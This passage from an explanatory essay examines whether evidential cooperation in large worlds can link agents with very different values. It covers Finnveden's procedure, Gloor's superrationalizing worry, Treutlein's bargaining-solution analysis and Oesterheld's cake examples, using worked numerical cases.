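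The group sizes cancel in Finnveden's condition because they affect the two sides of the bargain in opposite ways. If agents with other values greatly outnumber those who share Alice's, she has more potential helpers, which improves her side. But the others have correspondingly fewer, so they need more from each member of her group.

Having many different groups doesn't automatically help either. If each cooperator helps only one set of values besides her own, then on average each group receives help from as many agents as it has members, however many groups there are. Variety helps when one act serves several sets of values at once, since each group can then benefit from the cooperators in many others. Treutlein adds that if there are as many types as agents, a larger universe may not contain more agents of any one type, and the situation may resemble a game with only a few players.

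Someone who can't tell whether the link depends on values could still have reason to cooperate. Suppose both groups in the paperclip example give probability s to the view that values make no difference to the link, and the remaining probability to the view that there is no link across values. The correlation across values is then 0.2s, and the condition for a deal becomes 6s² > 1, which holds if s is above about 0.41. With the leverage of 100 on each side in Oesterheld's trade, s would only have to be above 0.01.

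But this bet is risky even in a large universe, because if links across values don't exist at all, all of Alice's fail together. If she had many independent links, each with a small chance of being real, she could be confident that some of them were. With s at 0.02 and a leverage of 100, there is a 98 per cent chance that she and everyone like her give something up for nothing, and a 2 per cent chance of a gain about a hundred times as large as the loss. An agent who maximises expected value should accept that gamble, provided she trusts her figure of 2 per cent. If she can't tell whether the right figure is 2 per cent or a tenth of that, the calculation doesn't settle whether she should accept.

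## Whether a general policy of cooperation can link unlike agents

So far Alice has been deciding whether to follow one particular deal. Some doubt that this decision is evidence about what agents with different values will do. Defenders of ECL respond by having her decide instead whether to adopt a general policy of serving the values of everyone who reasons in a certain way. Protecting a reef on Earth and hunting painlessly on a distant planet have nothing in common as acts, so there is little reason to expect one to be evidence of the other. But both could follow from that policy, and two very different agents might face the decision to adopt it in much the same form.

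Oesterheld's superrational cake cutting game shows why an agent might need such a decision even when the other agents think very much like her. Three players with strongly correlated decision procedures can send each other cake but can't communicate. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla cake, and likes vanilla twice as much. Player 2 has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much. Player 3 has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. Everyone gains if player 1 ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry cake and player 3 with two vanilla cakes. If players 1 and 2 each value a cake of their less favoured flavour at 1, and player 3 values any cake at 1, then player 1's total rises from 3 to 5, player 2's from 3 to 4 and player 3's from 1 to 2.

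Infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone. If player 1 sends player 2 a strawberry cake, she can't tell whether this is evidence that player 2 is sending her vanilla cake, or how much.

### Moving the choice up a level

Oesterheld's solution is for each player to choose a compromise utility function instead of a parcel of cake, and then do whatever that function favours in her own region. The function depends less on the details of anyone's position, so he thinks it is easier to judge what adopting it indicates about the others. He says this requires that if one agent chooses the function, everyone else chooses the same one, which he grants is "not necessarily the case".

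Gloor (2018) discusses this problem in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which he described as "half-baked and unpolished" when the Center on Long-Term Risk published it. He lists ways in which potential cooperators differ, such as how common their values are, how much cooperation would change their priorities, how much they know about one another and how mature their civilisations are. He thinks these differences complicate ECL but don't rule it out, because whether two agents face similar decisions depends on how abstractly each one views its decision. Agents can choose the general process for selecting rules of thumb, which he calls cooperation heuristics, that would produce the largest gains if everyone used it. Two agents who choose the same process may still act quite differently.

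Other defenders of ECL propose a simpler choice, in which an agent commits from now on to doing its best for the combined values of the agents it cooperates with in this way. They argue that this commitment is natural enough to occur to many kinds of agent, that these agents can make it, and that they are all in a reasonably similar position when they consider it. If so, it doesn't matter that their concrete options are nothing alike.

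### Finnveden's procedure

Finnveden gives the most detailed version. He counts "decide what to do using a certain algorithm" as an action, and proposes an algorithm. In his algorithm, an agent considers everyone else who is trying to decide what to do and looks for a joint policy, which assigns an act to each of them. The policy has to meet three criteria.

1. The agent expects her own values to do better if she follows the procedure than if she simply pursues them. To check this, she estimates how much more likely the others are to follow a similar procedure if she does.
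2. Every other agent expects the same for its own values. To check this, she estimates how much influence each of them thinks it has over her and over the rest.
3. The policy is easy to settle on. No alternative should be better for some participants and worse for none, judged by their own beliefs. It should divide the gains fairly. It should also either be an obvious choice or still work if the others arrive at a slightly different policy.

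The correlation is supposed to hold between agents' decisions to follow the procedure, which then determines how they act. Finnveden expects a strong correlation because the argument for following the procedure is so general. Under the procedure, an agent departs from her own priorities only when she expects her values to benefit, and nothing in the argument refers to her particular situation. An agent with other values can therefore use the same argument.

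Suppose Alice lives on Earth and cares only about reducing suffering. Bob lives on an unreachable planet, descends from solitary hunters, and cares only about intricate natural structures such as reefs. Alice can put all her money into a clinic or divert some of it to protecting a reef, which would be 1 unit worse by her values and 10 units better by his. Bob can spend all his time growing reefs or take the trouble to kill his prey painlessly, which would be 2 units worse by his values and 12 units better by hers. Each thinks the other is 30 percentage points more likely to follow the procedure if they follow it themselves than if they don't.

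If Alice protects the reef and Bob kills painlessly, Alice expects to gain 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 for the 1 she gives up, so the policy meets the first criterion. Bob expects to gain 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the 2 he gives up, so it also meets the second. But if Alice can vary how much she spends on the reef, both would still expect to gain if she did anywhere between about two-thirds and 3.6 times as much. The third criterion has to pick one policy from this range.

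The first two criteria also depend on an estimate of influence that the procedure doesn't supply. If Alice and Bob each put their influence at 5 percentage points instead of 30, no version of this deal benefits both. Each would follow the procedure and end up pursuing their own values, as they would have done without it. A general belief that the link is weak can therefore confirm itself, much like the linkings that Armstrong described.

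### Where the link gives out

Alice's decision to protect the reef involves several choices, and Bob has a counterpart to only some of them.

| Alice's choice | Bob's counterpart | Is her answer evidence of his? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to serve all cooperators' values or only her own | The same question | Plausibly, if the same argument settles it for both |
| How to weigh those values against each other | The same question | Only if both find the same rule obvious |
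| What the other cooperators value | The same question, with different evidence | Very little |
| Whether to fund the clinic or the reef | None | No |

The link could be strong in the first row and absent in the last. Suppose Alice has already decided to serve everyone's values and is now comparing two reefs. She learns nothing about Bob from choosing between them or from discovering that one is cheaper to protect.

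If the clinic then has an emergency and she is tempted to take the reef money back, she again faces a general question, whether to keep to the policy when it requires a sacrifice. Bob will presumably face temptations of his own. Finnveden notes that the parties gain only if they stick to their resolutions. Gloor warns that illusory commitments, which people make but can't carry out, weaken or destroy the gains. An agent who adopts the policy but abandons it at the first real sacrifice has evidence that others do the same.

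Even the first row holds only if Bob sees his situation as Alice sees hers. He may have no concept of compromise because his ancestors were solitary. He could still understand the argument for compromising, but he might class it with arguments for being generous to rivals, which his species has learned to distrust, and then he and Alice would be answering different questions.

### The rule one thinks one is following

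A single act can also fit several policies. When Alice protects the reef, she serves all cooperators' values, but she also supports a popular cause, does what her friends admire, and helps values that take little effort to help. Her act is evidence about Bob only through the policy that actually produced it.

Gloor calls the resulting mistake "superrationalizing", which means believing that you follow one cooperation heuristic while a different one guides your behaviour. He illustrates it with two invented value systems. Most cooperators share the priorities of the Straightforwardists, while hardly anyone shares those of the Complicatedists. The Straightforwardists decide that a crude rule is good enough and support whatever benefits many value systems. The Complicatedists worry that such a rule will neglect them, so they take special care of rare and difficult values. Each group imagines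 everyone else adopting its rule. But each chose its rule because of its own position, so the policy they really share is to adopt whichever rule favours one's own values, and they should infer that others are doing the same.

Complicatedists can also be too trusting. They might put all their effort into popular causes, reasoning that if they are diligent enough to do this, others will be diligent enough to notice who is well placed to help Complicatedism. But if even they never check whether they could help some rare value system, they have little reason to think that anyone else does. Gloor concludes that avoiding this kind of error takes good introspection and a very high level of rationality. The policy-level link is therefore less secure for humans than for an agent that can inspect its own reasoning.

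### Agreeing on the compromise

Even if Alice and Bob share the decision to compromise, they must still choose which compromise to make, and Treutlein proves that it matters whether they choose the same one. If every agent in his model maximises the same weighted sum of everyone's values, with a positive weight on each, nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. But if two agents use different weights and their options vary smoothly, someone could do better without anyone else doing worse.

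The earlier example of two civilisations with 100 units of resources each and square-root returns shows why. With equal weights, both divide their resources evenly and each gets 14.1, compared with 10 if they don't cooperate. If each instead gives its own values twice the weight of the other's, each spends 80 units on its own values and 20 on the other's, and gets 13.4. A civilisation that then moved one more unit to the other's values would lose about 0.06 and the other would gain about 0.11, so both would gain if both did it. Oesterheld similarly argues against biased weights on the grounds that agents who still favour their own values could always trade again.

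This disagreement is fairly harmless, because each side loses only about a sixth of the gain from cooperating. A one-sided disagreement does more damage, even though both civilisations would sincerely describe themselves as pursuing a compromise. If the first uses equal weights and the second gives its own values three times the weight, the first gets 10.2, which is hardly better than no cooperation. If the second gives its own values four times the weight, the first gets 9.5, which is worse than no cooperation.

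There is no neutral way to weight the agents' values. One method is to rescale everyone's values to run from 0 to 1 and add them up, but Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who made this agreement with a beggar would give up half her resources for very little. He would prefer everyone to gain equally, and he considers it promising to rescale values so that they have the same variance. Treutlein shows that equalizing variance can fail too. In his example, two players' values already have equal variance, so they get equal weight. The sum is highest if the first player gives up 1 unit so that the second gains 3, but the second is already doing all it can for the first, so it can't offer more in return.

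Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly, using a rule from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every player the same fraction of the most she could have gained. Suppose two of three players have identical values, and the three must divide 1 unit of gains between those values and the third player's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to each set of values, while the Nash solution gives two-thirds to the values that two players share. Only the Nash solution gives values more weight when more agents hold them, which matters a good deal when some values may have vastly more holders than others.

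Treutlein thinks agents are more likely to converge on the Nash bargaining solution (NBS). More bargaining models support it, its assumptions look less contrived, and his searches of the academic literature found more than ten times as many papers on it. He admits that the difference in paper counts may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first. The count is evidence about what human economists find natural, and Nash's fame can't have influenced anyone on Bob's planet. Treutlein calls his argument a judgement of psychological plausibility, and lists as an open question whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference "if I choose the NBS, other players are likely to do so, too".

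Both rules also require a baseline for what happens without an agreement. In that baseline, everyone might pursue their own values, or they might carry out threats meant to improve their bargaining position. Treutlein suspects that threats matter less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, but leaves the choice of baseline open.

When agents choose can matter as much as the rule they choose. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each receive two buttons for a distant cake machine. One button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20 per cent more to the other agent. Each agent can press only one. The first agent likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite preference. Neither yet knows which flavour the machine makes. Suppose that the flavours are equally likely and that the smaller portion is one cake. Each agent can then expect 1.5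 units of value if both keep their own cake, 1.8 if both send cake to each other, and 2.2 if they agree that all the cake will go to whoever likes it more. Their positions are symmetrical, so each can take its own acceptance of this agreement as evidence that the other accepts it too. If they then learn that the machine makes vanilla, the first agent gets nothing under the agreement, whereas it would have got 1 by keeping its cake.

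Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit before they learn too much. Gloor is sceptical that this works for ECL. Even people who have barely thought about the matter have a rough idea of whether such a commitment would favour their values. Someone who commits because she expects to win can't infer that those who expect to lose will commit too.

### Deals that leave someone out

Finnveden gives a case in which his own procedure goes wrong. Three players each have a button. The first player's button takes $1 from her and $1 from the third player, and gives the second player $3. The second player's button takes $1 from him and $1 from the third player, and gives the first player $3. The third player's button takes $1 from him and gives $1 to each of the others. Players can also send each other money.

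| Who presses | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| First and second | $2 | $2 | −$2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 |

If all three press, they have $3 between them. For the third player to break even, the other two can keep only $1.50 each, less than the $2 each they get by cooperating without him. So every three-way deal leaves either the third player worse off than if nobody had cooperated, or at least one of the others worse off than if they had excluded him.

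If the players follow the procedure literally, they make a deal in which all three end up with more than nothing. But the first player can reason that if she follows a procedure that benefits the second player at the third's expense, the second will probably do the same, which is all she wants. Finnveden thinks this outcome is more likely. The third player might then press his button in the hope that the others will compensate him, which would leave him at −$1.50 instead of −$2. To justify that, he would have to compare cooperating with being left out, but the baseline in the procedure is everyone pursuing their own values. Finnveden doesn't know how to write this into a general procedure, or whether the third player's hope would be reasonable.

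The example weakens the argument from generality. "Cooperate with everyone who follows this policy" and "cooperate with whoever can do the most for me" are equally abstract, and neither refers to anyone's particular values. If generality links agents, it links them through the second policy as easily as through the first.

Large compromises have the same problem even when nobody's cooperation harms a third party. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, but the Nash solution for all three players gives them 4.33 each and gives 5.67 to the third, who can do little for them. He proves that when the players' contributions to value are additive, there is always a deal that no group could leave and make all its members better off, provided that a departing group expects the others to respond with the efficient compromise among themselves that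 is worst for it. If the group expects the others each to pursue their own values instead, such a deal may not exist.

Oesterheld's partial answer is that an agent who uses tricks to exclude others gets evidence that others are excluding her. In the button game, the first player loses nothing by this, since nobody could profit by excluding her. In a large universe, however, an agent doesn't know how often agents with her values are in the third player's position, and the more often they are, the stronger her reason to include everyone. Finnveden also allows that the excluding deal may be less likely where fair treatment matters for other reasons.

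### Helping values one barely knows

To carry out a compromise, Alice has to know what would help. Oesterheld offers rules that require little knowledge. One is to leave a resource to agents with other prominent value systems if they need it badly and it is only mildly useful to oneself. Another is to favour acts that benefit many value systems at once. A third is that cooperators with roughly equal resources who are on opposite sides of an issue should both drop it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested that charities for and against gun control could redirect some of the spending that would cancel out to a cause that both support. Oesterheld also recommends asking whether cooperators with other values would plausibly reach the same decision, as a check against the self-serving rules that Gloor describes.

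Gloor's practical plan restricts the compromise to values that people on Earth hold. Alice would weight these values by how many people interested in ECL hold them and how influential those people are, then correct for accidents of history. She would ask the people who hold each set of values what would help, and occasionally pick an unfamiliar value system at random and spend an hour looking for easy ways to benefit it. Gloor argues that this restriction loses little, because cooperation only brings an agent a share of other agents' attention, and that share shrinks as the compromise includes more value systems.

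This deals with most of Alice's ignorance, but it also changes whom she trades with. If she helps only the values she finds on Earth, she should expect Bob to help only the values he finds on his planet. If nobody there minds suffering, he can follow the rule and still do nothing for her. Alice gains from civilisations that, like ours, contain both people who share her values and people who don't. The rule therefore works best for trade between humans with different ethical views and their counterparts elsewhere, and does little for trade with aliens whose values have no supporters here.

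### Whether values enter into the general choice

The reply answers one part of the sceptics' case well. Agents don't need matching options or matching acts, so it doesn't matter whether protecting a reef resembles hunting painlessly. The reply does less to answer the claim in *Why I think ECL shouldn’t make you update your cause prio* that entanglement mostly follows shared origins. Adopting a general policy is still a decision, so Buhler's conditions apply to it. The agents still differ in how they think, even if the choice leaves out the details of their circumstances.

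The general policy could do more to address DiGiovanni's worry about shared values, because values aren't part of the argument for it. If only that argument affected the decision, Alice's adopting the policy would be equally good evidence about what agents with her values and agents with Bob's will do. But several of the differences Gloor lists correlate with values. A Straightforwardist gives up little by adopting the policy, while a Complicatedist may give up a lot, so two Complicatedists will tend to respond to the argument more alike than a Complicatedist and a Straightforwardist will.

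Under Finnveden's inequality for large groups, whether any deal benefits both groups can depend on how much agents' values affect their decision to adopt the policy. Suppose that huge numbers of agents are in Alice's position and in Bob's, and that adopting the policy is equally good evidence about both groups. Suppose also that only a fifth of the help reaches the values it was meant for, because agents choose different compromises and misjudge what others want. Alice's side adds 10 units to the other's values for each unit it gives up, and Bob's side adds 6. The product of these figures is 60, which exceeds the required 25, so some deal benefits both groups. If values affect the decision enough to make the link between the groups half as strong as the link within each group, the product has to exceed 100, and no deal benefits both.

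Nobody has an estimate of either quantity for a real pair of unlike agents. Finnveden says only that the choice to follow his procedure is plausibly analogous to other agents' choices. He also asks whether the procedure still works when everyone is guessing wildly about everyone else's beliefs, and whether a human's rough attempt at it is evidence that far more capable agents carry out a better version. Such agents might change the procedure substantially after thinking about it.
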